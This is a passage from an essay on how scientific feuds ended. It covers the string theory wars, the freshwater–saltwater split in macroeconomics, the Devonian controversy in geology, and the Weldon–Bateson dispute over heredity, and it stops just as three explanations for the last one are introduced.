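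Duff thought the critics had done real damage. He quoted a June 2009 article in which an adviser to the European Union on research policy praised Smolin's analysis. Duff wrote that the two European research networks on string theory lost their funding "shortly after this was written," and asked whether that was a coincidence.

The dates don't support Duff. He did not name the networks, but two fit his description. ForcesUniverse's *Constituents, Fundamental Forces and Symmetries of the Universe* gives that network's contract as 48 months from 1 November 2004, and Masaryk University's *Superstring Theory* lists the other as running from January 2005 to December 2008. If these are the right networks, both had reached their planned end before the article appeared. ForcesUniverse had largely continued an earlier network, so its members may have hoped for another renewal. Hostile publicity might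 have hurt their chances, but Duff gives no evidence that it did.

European funding for string theory also continued. One training network listed in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, came from a 2008 call and included string theory among its aims. COST Action MP1210, a European network called The String Theory Universe, ran for four years from March 2013.

Duff had a somewhat better case in Britain, where one of the main research councils had dropped mathematical physics from its list of subjects. After physicists protested, the council restored the subject but removed string theory from its description. It also removed general relativity and quantum field theory, which Smolin and Woit had not attacked, so the change was probably not aimed at string theory in particular.

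### From wars to skirmishes

By 2015 Ritson and Camilleri saw growing signs that the controversy had subsided, and Nautilus wrote that the wars had settled down to "string skirmishes". One of these, between Woit and Polchinski, had lasted until Christmas Eve the previous year. Woit was on friendly terms with Greene, who worked one floor above him at Columbia and had joked about giving Woit a cut of his increased book sales.

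Meanwhile, many string theorists had moved on to other problems. In 1997 Juan Maldacena had proposed that a string theory in one space is equivalent to an ordinary quantum theory, without gravity, on the boundary of that space. A calculation that is too hard in one theory may be manageable in the other. Physicists used the equivalence to model the hot plasma that forms when heavy nuclei collide, and Abhishek Agarwal, a physicist who had worked on string theory, told Nautilus that it now motivated most research in the field. He thought that cutting off funds in the mid-1990s would have prevented the discovery. Rovelli answered that so much effort was bound to produce something useful, and that a useful technique is no evidence that the world is made of strings.

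The books can't have started this change, since Maldacena's proposal came nine years before them. They may have made it easier for physicists to say in public that the search for a theory of everything was not going well, but Smolin had already heard young string theorists talk of a "crisis" while he was writing.

The public feud best fits the ending that McMullin called abandonment. It faded because many string theorists lost interest in the original goal and the audience tired of the insults. The participants did not come to agree on the merits, and no authority made them stop. Nobody had established by then how much groupthink affected hiring.

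The scientific controversy has not ended. In the IAI interview *String theory is dead*, Woit argues that the remaining string theorists have given up on the theory's original vision. Nowry (2024), in *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, still attacked the claim that a theory can earn support without experiments. He believed someone could have made an equally good case for the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. By late 2026, no experiment had detected a string or an extra dimension.

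Critics and defenders of string theory agree at least partly on what would settle the dispute. Woit wrote beneath his blog post *The Dynamics of Cats on Yarn Theory* that he would look like a fool if the collider found supersymmetry in a pattern that picked out one version of string theory and led to successful predictions. The string theorist Matthew Kleban told Nautilus that a powerful enough accelerator could show whether strings exist, because they would resonate at particular energies, much as a guitar string resonates at particular frequencies. This would take far more energy than any existing machine can reach.

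## Why did macroeconomists split into schools, and did they converge?

Unlike string theorists, who lack data that could settle their dispute, macroeconomists get new figures on prices and jobs every month. They still split into rival schools in the 1970s over what causes recessions, whether governments can do anything about them, and what a model of the economy should look like. Many macroeconomists think the schools have since come together, though some still accuse others of bad science.

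### Salt water and fresh water

Keynesians, who followed the British economist John Maynard Keynes, dominated the field in the 1960s. They thought most recessions start when people and firms spend less. Wages and prices are slow to fall, so employers cut jobs. In their view, the government can then help by spending more or cutting taxes, and the central bank by lowering interest rates.

The challengers, who became known as new classical economists, included Robert Lucas at Chicago and Thomas Sargent at Minnesota. They objected that Keynes had simply assumed that wages adjust slowly. They wanted every equation to follow from the choices of people pursuing their own interests, in markets where prices adjust until supply equals demand. They also assumed rational expectations, meaning that people make the best forecasts they can from the information they have. Later members of the school blamed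 recessions mainly on changes in supply, such as slower technical progress.

*Is Economics a House Divided?*, by Önder and Terviö, credits the economist Robert Hall with naming the two sides "freshwater" and "saltwater" after the places where their leading members worked. The freshwater economists were at Chicago, Minnesota and Rochester, which are near lakes, and the saltwater economists were Keynesians at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), near the Atlantic. In 1976 Hall called the division a gross oversimplification and graded economists by salinity, comparing Lucas to Lake Michigan, Sargent to distilled water, and the Keynesian Arthur Okun to the Salton Sea, a Californian lake saltier than the ocean.

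Much of the argument was about the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation matches expectations, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation. If people expect 2 per cent inflation and get 4, unemployment falls to 5 per cent, but it returns to 6 once they expect 4. A government therefore can't keep unemployment at 5 per cent by accepting 4 per cent inflation, though an economist looking at the figures might conclude that it can. If people judge only by past inflation, the government can keep surprising them for a while by letting inflation rise every year. If they have rational expectations, they also take the government's policy into account, so a predictable policy does not surprise them even at first.

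A Keynesian could accept all of this and still think policy works. If workers and employers have signed a two-year wage agreement, for example, the central bank can react to events that neither side foresaw. Stanley Fischer at MIT was working on such models by 1977.

### The 1978 conference

In June 1978 the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, part of the American central bank, held a conference in Edgartown, Massachusetts, on why inflation and unemployment were both so high. Lucas and Sargent, in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*, called Keynesian predictions "wildly incorrect" and said economists had to sort through the "wreckage". In the late 1960s, Keynesian models had predicted that the United States could keep unemployment at 4 per cent if it accepted 4 per cent inflation. Instead, in the 1970s inflation rose above 10 per cent and unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s.

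Lucas and Sargent thought the Keynesian models had failed because they relied on people behaving the same way under new policies as they had under old ones. In their own theory, a baker who sees the price of bread rise can't tell at first whether people want more bread or all prices are rising. She bakes more, then cuts back when she learns that all prices have risen. Inflation therefore raises output only while it surprises people, and the central bank can't raise average output through any systematic policy. Lucas and Sargent admitted that nobody had yet built a model of their kind as detailed as the large Keynesian ones, and hoped that the existing ones were prototypes.

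Robert Solow of MIT, best known for his theory of economic growth, replied in the closing session with *Summary and Evaluation*. He read out ten of their harshest phrases and said the vocabulary reminded him of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice-president, who was famous for insulting his critics. He graded the standard models B or B minus. His main objection was that labour markets plainly do not clear. He argued that if an unemployed man would gladly do his old job at the wage his former colleagues still earn, then the supply of labour exceeds demand at that wage, and no elaborate story about misinformation is needed. He thought economists could explain the 1970s by adding food and oil supply shocks to their models, but warned that anyone can patch up a model after the fact.

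Solow also credited Lucas and Sargent with the valuable point that what looks like a change in the economy's structure is often the economy reacting to its own past. He even wished they were right, because equilibrium economics was the one thing he knew how to do well.

### Did sarcasm cause the split?

Paul Romer studied on both sides of the split, at MIT from 1977 to 1979 and then at Chicago, where Lucas was one of his advisers. To explain the split, he argued in a 2015 blog post, *Solow's Choice*, that Lucas and Sargent were right about the large Keynesian models but claimed too soon that their own models could guide policy. In his account, Solow feared that the central bank would listen to them, so he answered a serious challenge with sarcasm. Lucas and his supporters then decided that discussion was pointless and stopped talking to outsiders.

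In *What Went Wrong in Macro*, Romer wrote that the resulting group put loyalty before evidence, like a platoon on a battlefield. Its members adopted real business cycle models, which explain recessions by changes in technology and leave no role for money. Romer thought these models fitted the evidence even worse than Lucas's first model. The group also replaced statistical estimation with calibration, choosing a model's numbers so that the model matches selected facts. In Romer's explanation, as in Merton's account of status contests, an insult leads to two groups that can't learn from each other.

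The text of Solow's speech supports only part of Romer's complaint. Romer took "yes dear, yes dear" as Solow's dismissal of Lucas and Sargent, and asked what evidence anyone could cite against a position stated that way. Solow had said that if they were exaggerating so that people would not say "yes, dear" to them, he would be on their side. Romer also took offence at the phrase "identifying restrictions, whatever those words mean", which he thought signalled that Solow would not discuss how the models were used to separate causes from correlations. Solow was describing people in the streets of Edgartown who couldn't care less about the subject. When a critic suggested that this was a joke, Romer replied in *Reactions to Solow's Choice* that he did not see anything funny in it. Romer was right that Solow said little about separating causes from correlations, but Solow did discuss the substance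 of Lucas and Sargent's theory.

The programme on the Boston Fed's *After The Phillips Curve* page lists Benjamin Friedman, not Solow, as the official critic of Lucas and Sargent's paper. Lucas and Sargent later added a footnote, partly in response to Friedman, acknowledging that Keynesians had often derived their equations from individual choices. So the two sides were still answering each other's arguments at the conference where, in Romer's view, the discussion broke down.

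Contempt also predated the conference, and not all Keynesians had started out contemptuous. Robert Waldmann pointed out in *Paul Romer on "The Trouble With Macroecomics"* that in 1971 the Keynesian James Tobin had called a paper by Lucas "an outstanding original theoretical paper". By Romer's own dating, Lucas said in the academic year 1975–76 that seminar audiences met Keynesian theorising with whispers and giggles.

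Bruegel's *The history of the macroeconomic divide*, a summary of the 2015 exchange, includes two objections to the importance Romer gave Solow. Charles Steindel was baffled by this emphasis because Solow no longer dominated macroeconomics at MIT. Paul Krugman added that Fischer and Rudi Dornbusch were the leading teachers there, and that they had tried to reconcile the two sides by combining rational expectations with slow-moving wages and prices. Romer answered that Solow looked more influential from outside, and that neither Fischer nor Dornbusch had attended the conference. But he conceded that they had responded just as he thought Solow should have, and that Lucas's followers closed ranks anyway. If a respectful reply from MIT's leading teachers made no difference, a kinder speech from Solow probably wouldn't have prevented the split.

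Krugman guessed that Lucas's group had ridiculed Keynesians too loudly to admit that the recession of the early 1980s was a problem for their theory. The American central bank had raised interest rates sharply and publicly to bring down inflation. According to Lucas's theory, a policy that the public knew about should have lowered inflation without lowering output, but a deep recession followed.

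John Cochrane, a Chicago economist, drew a different lesson from the same events. In *Lucas and Sargent revisited* (2014), he stressed that inflation fell far faster than Keynesians had thought possible. The recession counted against Lucas's theory, but the rapid fall in inflation also counted against models in which expectations change slowly. A new classical economist could also argue that people did not believe the central bank, but would then need evidence of what they did believe.

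The new classical economists did change their minds about money. Robert Barro, one of their leaders, conceded in *New Classicals and Keynesians, or the Good Guys and the Bad Guys* (1989) that their first theory had failed to explain an important role for money in recessions. But many of them then turned to models in which money hardly mattered, rather than moving towards the Keynesians. Lucas later said that Edward Prescott, who helped to invent these models, had impressed him at another Boston Fed conference, in October 1978, with a new way of comparing theory with data. Brad DeLong, a Keynesian at Berkeley, cited this memory in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) and told Romer not to blame Lucas's views on Solow's manners. Lucas's account may be unreliable, because he was looking back after more than twenty years and scientists usually say that evidence led them to their views, as the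 biochemists in Gilbert and Mulkay's interviews did. Still, it gives him a reason to change course that had nothing to do with Solow.

DeLong's main complaint was that only one side had stopped reading the other. In Equitable Growth's *In Which I Agree in Part and Dissent in Part*, he wrote that saltwater economists still assigned new classical papers to their students, while freshwater economists mostly ignored the New Keynesians, who rebuilt Keynesian theory with the new methods. He thought Lucas's group cut off contact because MIT would not accept its conclusions about policy. Romer's explanation, quoted in David Glasner's *Romer v. Lucas* (2015), is more forgiving. Romer suspected that Lucas's group had wrongly taken the hostility of people like Solow as a sign of unreasoning resistance at places like MIT, even though rational expectations was about to become dominant in MIT's doctoral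 programme.

According to Bruegel, the British economist Simon Wren-Lewis blamed the split on a technical mistake by the Keynesians. If people have rational expectations and the traditional Phillips curve is correct, unemployment departs from its normal level only at random, so policy has no role. Many Keynesians therefore attacked rational expectations, when they could have revised the Phillips curve, as the New Keynesians later did. This explains the hostility better than Solow's sense of humour, because it shows why a whole school would feel threatened. But it doesn't explain why Lucas's followers also ignored Fischer, who had accepted their assumption. For that we need DeLong's point about policy, Krugman's about pride, or both. In *The day macroeconomics changed* (2015), Wren-Lewis himself called it "ludicrous" to trace so much to a single day.

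### Who cited whom

Most of the people who described the freshwater economists as isolated were their opponents, so citation data provide a useful check. Önder and Terviö studied citations in 102 economics journals from 1990 to 2010. They gave each article the same total weight, divided among the works it cited, so that long reference lists would not count for more. They excluded citations within a university and tried every way of dividing the top 20 academic departments into two groups of ten. They chose the division with the fewest citations between groups, relative to the number expected if every department had the same citing habits.

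They did not give the computer a list of freshwater departments, but its groups largely matched the familiar division. It put Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley in one group, and Chicago, Minnesota, Rochester and Carnegie Mellon in the other. On average, a department gave 13.67 units to another in its own group and 11.76 to one in the other, a difference of about 16 per cent.

Some division will look strongest even in random data, so Önder and Terviö also shuffled the departments' citing habits thousands of times and looked for the strongest division each time. They almost never found a division as strong as the one in the real data. They then repeated the analysis for nine fields, using the 16 most influential departments in each.

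| Field | Extra citations within the same group | Level that 95% of shuffled networks stayed below |
|---|---|---|
| Econometrics | 40.8% | 14.0% |
| Macroeconomics | 32.6% | 11.5% |
| Public economics | 31.7% | 15.9% |
| Growth and development | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| International economics | 18.8% | 13.1% |
| Labour economics | 17.3% | 7.8% |
| Microeconomic theory | 13.8% | 10.8% |
| Industrial organisation | 11.2% | 12.8% |
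| Finance | 2.8% | 10.2% |

Macroeconomics was unusually divided, but econometrics, which develops statistical methods for economics, was even more divided. Its groups also differed from those in macroeconomics, with Harvard and MIT on opposite sides. Önder and Terviö thought ideology was an unlikely explanation for the split in econometrics. They suggested hiring and specialisation instead, since people tend to cite their former colleagues and teachers. These could also explain part of the division in macroeconomics.

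The study doesn't fit well with DeLong's claim that only one side ignored the other. Berkeley and MIT favoured saltwater authors, just as Minnesota and Rochester favoured freshwater ones. But the study covered economics as a whole and began more than a decade after the split, so it can't show who stopped reading whom around 1980. The division was also weakening, as the extra citations within groups, measured across all fields, fell from 18.9 per cent in 1990–99 to 13.7 per cent in 2001–10. The two groups cited each other too often for this to be a schism, at least in the sense of ignoring each other's work completely.

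### Blanchard's survey

Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, thinks the schools have largely converged. For *Convergence* (2025), he wrote to 50 leading researchers and received 27 replies. Asked whether the field had largely converged in its methods and main explanations of economic fluctuations, 17 said yes, 6 said no and 4 did not take a side. Twenty-four considered slow-moving prices and wages essential to explaining fluctuations, and three did not. Lucas and Sargent had objected to that assumption in 1978. Seventeen thought the convergence was in the right direction, and six did not.

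Many of the respondents who said yes had reservations. One called much of the convergence "an unfortunate stale echo chamber". Several still disagreed about what sets off recessions. Others accepted the idea that prices adjust slowly, but without much enthusiasm, and one explained that economists knew no other way to make demand or monetary policy matter. The 17 who saw convergence were only about a third of the people Blanchard asked. Nobody had asked the same questions in 1986, so his survey can't measure how far opinions have moved.

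Both schools gave something up. Blanchard reported that a theoretical paper must now start from the choices of people and firms, as Lucas and Sargent wanted, but these people may be short-sighted or make poor forecasts, and prices may be slow to change. The standard New Keynesian model has three equations: one for spending, one for prices and one for the central bank's interest rate. Blanchard considers the first two obviously false descriptions of reality, but he values the model as a base to which researchers can add more realistic parts.

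He attributed the convergence to "the force of facts and open discussions". Much of the discussion took place at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organisation whose members come from many universities. Fischer founded its annual macroeconomics conference in 1986 and made sure that people with very different views debated each other. The first two papers in its published proceedings came from opposite sides. One was about the role money might play in a real business cycle model, and in the other Blanchard and Lawrence Summers argued that a fall in demand can have lasting effects. The debate was still tense at times. In 2004 Ellen McGrattan strongly attacked a paper arguing that the real business cycle model did not fit the facts, but she did so as its invited discussant, and each side could read what the other had written.

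Blanchard believed the NBER had helped avoid a schism that could well have followed the tensions of the late 1970s. He gave particular credit to Hall, who ran its programme on economic fluctuations for many years and had also given the two sides their names. This is plausible, because a shared venue with a prestigious publication gives rivals a reason to keep turning up. But Blanchard edited the proceedings from 1989 to 1993, and he did not compare macroeconomics with a field that lacked such a venue. Access to the venue also did not ensure that everyone listened, since the freshwater group that Romer described as isolated had it too.

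### After the crash

In the summer of 2008, Blanchard said macroeconomics was in a good state. That autumn the financial system nearly collapsed, and a new public feud began over why economists had not seen it coming and what governments should do. Krugman attacked the profession in the New York Times in 2009. Cochrane replied in *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?* that Krugman had "no interesting ideas whatsoever" about the crisis and no contact with people who did.

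These insults did not necessarily reflect relations across the field. *Macro, what have you done for me lately? (2012)* quotes Stephen Williamson, who found macroeconomics fairly tranquil compared with the 1970s and thought that most people in it now spoke the same language. Krugman, describing the field at the same time, thought it was in a rotten state. Economists who share a language can still disagree about whether the claims made in it are true.

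Romer argued that not all macroeconomists were practising science. Another *Must-Read* (2015) post from Equitable Growth reproduces a passage from August 2015 in which he accused freshwater economists of following a coordinated "adversarial method", arguing like lawyers and leaving out whatever hurt their case. A year later he also criticised the models that both schools had come to share. The World Economics Association's *Economic Depression* quotes his claim that "for more than three decades, macroeconomics has gone backwards".

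Romer complained, in part, that the new models were no better than the old ones at separating causes from correlations, and were harder to check. Suppose the data show only that two causes together reduced output by 10 per cent. One economist can attribute 8 points to the first and 2 to the second, another can do the reverse, and both accounts will fit the data perfectly. A large model may contain many choices like this. Blanchard's survey doesn't refute this complaint, because economists who agree about how to build a model may still have no good way to tell which version of it is right.

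### Evidence, tools and exclusion

Evidence did change some minds. Romer reported that Lucas, in a 2013 introduction to his collected papers, accepted that active monetary policy can help stabilise the economy. One of Blanchard's respondents thought disputes over method had calmed down because macroeconomists had done much more empirical work in the previous twenty years. Nearly all macroeconomists accept that prices move slowly, though many find the assumption inelegant, and it is hard to see why they would accept it without the evidence.

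But a lack of evidence doesn't explain why the schools took so long to converge. Chatelain and Ralf (2017), in *Publish and Perish*, point out that figures showing the effects of monetary policy were available by 1982, and that anyone could check at a supermarket whether prices changed every week. In their account, leaders of the two schools struck a bargain between 1992 and 1997. The real business cycle side accepted slow-moving prices and the New Keynesians accepted random shocks to productivity, after each had refused the other's assumption for ten to fifteen years. Economists had also developed most parts of the joint model by 1983, so they were not waiting for better tools. Loyalty to their schools probably caused some of the delay, though they also needed time to learn how to combine the parts.

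The shared tools did help once economists were willing to use them. An economist who doubted that prices moved slowly could change that part of a colleague's model and see what happened, without rejecting the rest. Blanchard saw this in the arguments over inflation after the COVID-19 pandemic, which were mostly about how large each cause had been. Such disagreements are much easier to study than Solow's disagreement with Lucas and Sargent over whether unemployment meant that a market had failed to clear.

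Chatelain and Ralf also suggest a less flattering reason for the decline of real business cycle models. Central banks employ many macroeconomists, and they could hardly keep hiring people in whose models central banks had no role. This is a guess, but it would explain why a theory might lose supporters even if nobody refuted it.

Some economists left academic macroeconomics or never entered it. Brookings' *Responding to Professor Krugman's Opus* says that many gave it up because there seemed to be no way to fight a mistaken consensus. Forecasters outside the universities kept using the large Keynesian models. Romer at first said that work on these models had collapsed, then corrected himself, and later became less confident that good science ruled them out. Blanchard objected to journal editors who demand that every paper fit its idea into a model of the whole economy, which can discourage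 someone with a good idea about one part of it.

None of Blanchard's respondents proposed a fundamentally different approach to macroeconomics, but he had surveyed only mainstream researchers, most of them members of an NBER programme. This left out the economists most likely to propose one. Blanchard admitted that his choice of respondents might have biased the result, but argued that dissenters had not agreed on an alternative and that some of their ideas, such as Hyman Minsky's work on financial markets, had entered the mainstream.

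## How did feuds end in geology and genetics when those sciences were new?

Macroeconomists quarrelled inside a discipline that already had its own departments, journals and degrees. Geology in the 1830s and the study of heredity around 1900 were much less established. Most leading British geologists were gentlemen who paid for their own research, and the word "genetics" dates only from 1905. Each science had a bitter quarrel that ended in an answer combining parts of both sides' views. The geologists reached theirs in about eight years. The geneticists took closer to twenty, and one of the main opponents died twelve years before they reached it.

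### Coal plants in the wrong place

Where rocks lie undisturbed, the youngest layers are on top. By 1830 geologists had put most of Britain's younger layers in order. They had also found that each set of layers has its own fossils, so they could match rocks in distant places. Older rocks were more difficult, because folding had jumbled them and heat and pressure had destroyed many of their fossils. Much of Devon consists of such rock, a dark, hard kind that quarrymen called greywacke.

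In 1834 Henry De la Beche, who was surveying Devon, reported fossil plants in the greywacke that were almost identical to plants from the Coal Measures, the much younger layers that supplied Britain's coal. Roderick Murchison, a rich former soldier, thought this was impossible. He had found no land plants in the very old rocks he was studying in Wales and its borders, rocks he soon named Silurian. He had never seen the Devon rocks, but he told the Geological Society of London that De la Beche must have mapped them wrongly and that the plants had to come from young rock lying on top.

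The two men also disagreed about method. Murchison thought that the same fossils meant the same age everywhere. De la Beche thought a species might have flourished in Devon at a different time than elsewhere, and he gave more weight to the type of rock. Digging for coal in very old rocks might make sense if De la Beche was right, but would waste a fortune if Murchison was. De la Beche also depended on his government salary, so a charge of incompetent mapping threatened his living. In a letter to another geologist, he imagined showing his nose to Murchison's party and being told he couldn't have one, because they had classed him among men without noses before they saw him.

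### A position nobody had held

Both men turned out to be partly wrong. In July 1836 Murchison went to Devon with Adam Sedgwick, a Cambridge professor who had at first supported De la Beche. They found that the layers with the plants lay in a large trough at the top of the pile, and De la Beche accepted the correction. But Murchison had also predicted an unconformity between those layers and the ancient greywacke below, meaning a gap where a long stretch of time has left no rock. He and Sedgwick could not find one, and De la Beche insisted there wasn't one.

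This was a problem for every existing theory. Without a gap, the layers just below the plants could be only slightly older than the plants. So either coal plants had lived in Silurian times, which the fossils elsewhere contradicted, or the ancient-looking greywacke was fairly young. Robert Austen, a local geologist, then collected fossils from the disputed layers. Many resembled those of the Coal Measures, some were new, and none was Silurian.

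In 1839 Murchison proposed that the rocks below the plants belonged to a period between the Silurian and the Carboniferous, the period of the Coal Measures. British geologists already knew a rock in that position, the Old Red Sandstone, but it looked quite different from the Devon rocks and its main fossils were fish. Geologists later worked out that it had formed in fresh water and the Devon rocks in the sea. Murchison and Sedgwick named the new period the Devonian. This solution required Murchison to give up his claim of a gap and his rule that rocks of the same age always contain the same fossils, and De la Beche to give up his claim that the greywacke was very old.

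The proposal nearly failed its first test, according to the University of Virginia's *Devonian Controversy*, a summary of the fullest history of the dispute. Murchison and Sedgwick went to the Rhineland, where Murchison reclassified most of the ancient rock as Devonian and then had to change much of it back. Sedgwick lost all confidence in a theory he had put his name to six months earlier. William Lonsdale and other fossil specialists in London then examined what the two had collected and found a distinct group of fossils intermediate between the Silurian and the Carboniferous. In Russia, Murchison found Old Red fish and Devon shells together in the same beds. Hindsight may explain why Geikie (1905) wrote that the two men "succeeded in demonstrating" the new system on their Rhineland trip, despite their confusion at the time.

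The historian and former palaeontologist Martin Rudwick reconstructed the dispute from letters and notebooks, sometimes day by day. Rudwick (2016), in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, counts about a dozen leading geologists in what Collins would call the core set. Nearly all of them accepted the Devonian period. Two marginal figures held out, and they disagreed with each other.

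Rudwick denies that either side won. He argues that opponents repeatedly forced each other to change their positions, until a third view emerged that neither side had foreseen. Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist who admired Rudwick's book, disagreed in The New York Review of Books in 1986. He thought Murchison had plainly won, because the most important question was whether fossils can date rocks, and they can. Gould is right about which idea mattered most to later geology, but Rudwick's account is the better guide to what the argument contributed. A geologist who had simply taken Murchison's side in 1834 would have believed in a gap that did not exist and put the plants in the right place for partly the wrong reasons.

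### Behind closed doors and out in the field

The members of the Geological Society argued mostly in person. SHIPS's *Debating Glacial Theory, 1842*, a teaching guide, describes the leading members sitting along the two sides of a long table, as in Parliament, with lesser members on the back benches. Someone read a paper and the others discussed it, which was unusual. *Making public ahead of print* (Fyfe and Moxham, 2016) reports that an earlier president of the Royal Society, Britain's oldest scientific society, had opposed discussion, and that the Fellows introduced it only in the 1840s. The geologist William Fitton wrote in 1827 that the object of the Geological Society's discussions was "not victory but truth".

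The members did not always live up to that ideal. Letters and diaries in Bunbury, Lyell and colleagues (2003), *Recollections of Darwin, 1837-51*, describe wit, bad temper and one discussion that a speaker ruined with buffoonery. At a meeting some years after the Devonian dispute, De la Beche lost his self-control while arguing about how slate forms. He and his opponent still parted as good friends, and by the next morning his opponent's paper seemed to have made an impression on De la Beche. The witness, Edward Forbes, worked for De la Beche and may have described him kindly, but he also reported that neither man had argued very clearly.

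By the time a Devonian paper reached print, its author had usually heard the objections and revised it. Keeping the arguments out of print probably made it easier to change sides, because a geologist who had only spoken for a theory had less to retract. The insults stayed mostly in letters, such as one in which Murchison told Sedgwick that De la Beche was "a dirty dog". The worst episodes came when the geologists argued outside the Society. De la Beche felt ambushed at a large meeting in Bristol in 1836. In an 1839 article, Murchison accused De la Beche of using other people's findings without credit, then presented the absence of the gap as his and Sedgwick's own discovery. Murchison later apologised for some of his sharper remarks.

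Private debate could settle the dispute only because the geologists could check each other's claims. Anyone with time and money could visit the same Devon cliffs, and collectors could send fossils to London for other specialists to identify. Seeing a gap in folded rock takes skill, and Ross (1997), in *The Great Devonian Controversy*, a review that shares its title with Rudwick's book, notes that one geologist went on claiming to have found it. But Murchison himself had predicted the gap, and he and his ally failed to find it, so nobody could blame a hostile observer. The physicists who built bars to check Joseph Weber's claims of gravitational waves were in a much worse position, because they could not show him that their bars worked.

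The Society's privacy also kept people out. Gould estimated that nearly a hundred men took part in the dispute but only a dozen or so mattered. He wrote that these men used or ignored anyone who was of the wrong class or could not get to London. Austen supplied much of the fossil evidence, but Murchison gave him no credit. The Society did not admit women until 1919.

### Weldon and Bateson

Raphael Weldon and William Bateson, who later quarrelled over heredity, began as friends. They met as Cambridge students in 1879, and Weldon, a year older, became something of a mentor to Bateson. Both wanted to know how new species arise. They were still on friendly terms in 1888, when Weldon ended a teasing letter by asking when Bateson was coming to crush him (Davis 2022, *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*).

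Weldon and Bateson came to study different kinds of variation. Traits can vary continuously, like human height, or discontinuously, like flower colour in a plant whose flowers are either red or white. Weldon and his wife Florence measured hundreds of shrimps and crabs, and found that traits that distinguished one crab species from another also varied within each species. He concluded that evolution works by slow selection among small differences. Bateson bred plants, often saw traits that came in two sharply distinct forms, and concluded that species can arise in jumps.

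Weldon's ally was Karl Pearson, a mathematician who developed new statistical methods to analyse the crabs. The two became known as biometricians and built on Francis Galton's studies of human families. In an example from *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding*, parents whose average height is 9 centimetres above the population's mean have children who average 6 centimetres above it. A rule like this predicts averages well but doesn't explain how a parent passes on height.

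The friendship broke down in Nature. In 1894 Weldon reviewed Bateson's book on variation for the journal. He praised its facts but blamed several errors on Bateson's poor knowledge of the subject's history. Bateson complained to Galton about Weldon's crab work. The next year the two men argued in print about whether gardeners had produced the cineraria, a garden flower, gradually or in jumps, and each accused the other of misusing sources. Weldon finally wrote to Bateson that if he insisted on taking any opposition as a personal attack, "I may regret your attitude but I can do nothing to change it."

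In 1900 three botanists drew attention to forgotten experiments from the 1860s, in which a monk named Gregor Mendel had crossed yellow-seeded peas with green-seeded ones. The first generation was all yellow, but a quarter of the next was green. In modern terms, each plant carries two copies of a gene and passes on one at random, and the yellow version is dominant, so one copy is enough to make the seed yellow. Bateson championed Mendel's work. Weldon objected that real peas vary gradually from yellow to green, and that Mendel's neat ratios might come from the inbred plants he had started with.

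The two sides also fought over who controlled publication. Bateson refereed a paper that Pearson had submitted to the Royal Society in 1900, and the Society circulated Bateson's criticisms before it had printed the paper in full. Weldon suggested to Pearson that they start their own journal. The journal, Biometrika, first appeared in 1901. Weldon used it to attack Mendel's work, and Bateson answered with a book. By 1904, according to Davis, Nature's editor was refusing to print any more letters between Weldon and Bateson on the subject.

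### Cambridge, August 1904

That August, the British Association for the Advancement of Science met in Cambridge, with Bateson as president of its zoology section. He used his address to call the statistical approach "a misleading instrument". The next morning two of his collaborators, Edith Saunders and C. C. Hurst, reported that their plants and rabbits followed Mendel's rules. Arthur Darbishire, a former student of Weldon's who had bred mice under Weldon's supervision to test Mendelism, spoke between them and admitted that some of his results seemed to confirm it.

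Weldon replied that until there were better experiments, biologists should prefer Galton and Pearson's descriptions to a hidden mechanism that nobody could demonstrate. Bateson answered that only Mendel's theory made sense of so many scattered facts. Towards the end, Pearson proposed a three-year truce, saying that investigation rather than debate could settle the matter.

Accounts of the meeting differ. In Davis's account, the chairman gave up on the excited crowd and said, "Let them fight it out!" Shan, in *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry*, quotes a 1904 report in which the chairman closed by saying the debate had been of much value. Pearson remembered Bateson holding up volumes of Biometrika as proof of his opponents' folly and refusing the truce. Bateson's ally Reginald Punnett remembered a complete victory, but he wrote that in 1950, and Shan suspects that historians have relied too heavily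 on his memoir.

Weldon spent his last years on the dispute and refused to take a holiday while it was unsettled. He died of pneumonia in 1906, at 46. Pearson and many others who knew him partly blamed overwork.

### How separate genes make a smooth curve

Both sides had usually assumed that Mendel's genes would produce sharp differences. Suppose instead that a plant's height is 100 centimetres plus a little for each "tall" copy of a gene it carries, and that two parents each have one tall and one short copy of every gene that affects height. With one such gene and 10 centimetres added per tall copy, their offspring come in three heights. With five genes and 2 centimetres added per tall copy, each offspring has ten copies, each equally likely to be tall or short. The number of tall copies then follows the same odds as the number of heads in ten coin tosses.

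| Height of offspring | One gene | Five genes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cm | 25% | 0.1% |
| 102 cm | – | 1.0% |
| 104 cm | – | 4.4% |
| 106 cm | – | 11.7% |
| 108 cm | – | 20.5% |
| 110 cm | 50% | 24.6% |
| 112 cm | – | 20.5% |
| 114 cm | – | 11.7% |
| 116 cm | – | 4.4% |
| 118 cm | – | 1.0% |
| 120 cm | 25% | 0.1% |

With five genes, the heights already form a bell-shaped curve. Differences in soil and light would blur the 2-centimetre steps, so someone measuring the plants would see continuous variation, even though every gene follows Mendel's rules.

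Ronald Fisher, a young mathematician, worked out the general case in a 1918 paper. He had taken up both Mendelian genetics and Galton's ideas as a student at Cambridge, according to *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*. He had to answer an objection from Pearson, who had calculated in 1904 that under Mendel's theory, the correlation between parent and child should be one third if one version of each gene is fully dominant. The correlation for human height was about one half, so the theory seemed to fail.

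Fisher divided the variance, a measure of how widely a trait varies, into parts. Let A be the share that comes from adding up the effects of separate gene copies, and D the share that comes from dominance. If people choose their partners without regard to height, then

correlation between parent and child = A/2

correlation between siblings = A/2 + D/4

With full dominance and both versions of each gene equally common, A is 2/3 and D is 1/3, which gives Pearson's correlation of one third. With no dominance, as in the plant example, A is 1 and the correlation is one half. Siblings were slightly more alike in height than parents and children, as the formulas imply if there is some dominance. Fisher also allowed for the tendency of tall people to marry each other. The biometricians' measurements therefore fitted Mendel's theory.

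### Three explanations

Fisher's mathematics didn't end the public feud, which had largely stopped ten years earlier. By then, most biologists had become Mendelians without any proof that the two approaches were compatible. Historians and sociologists have explained this in three main ways.

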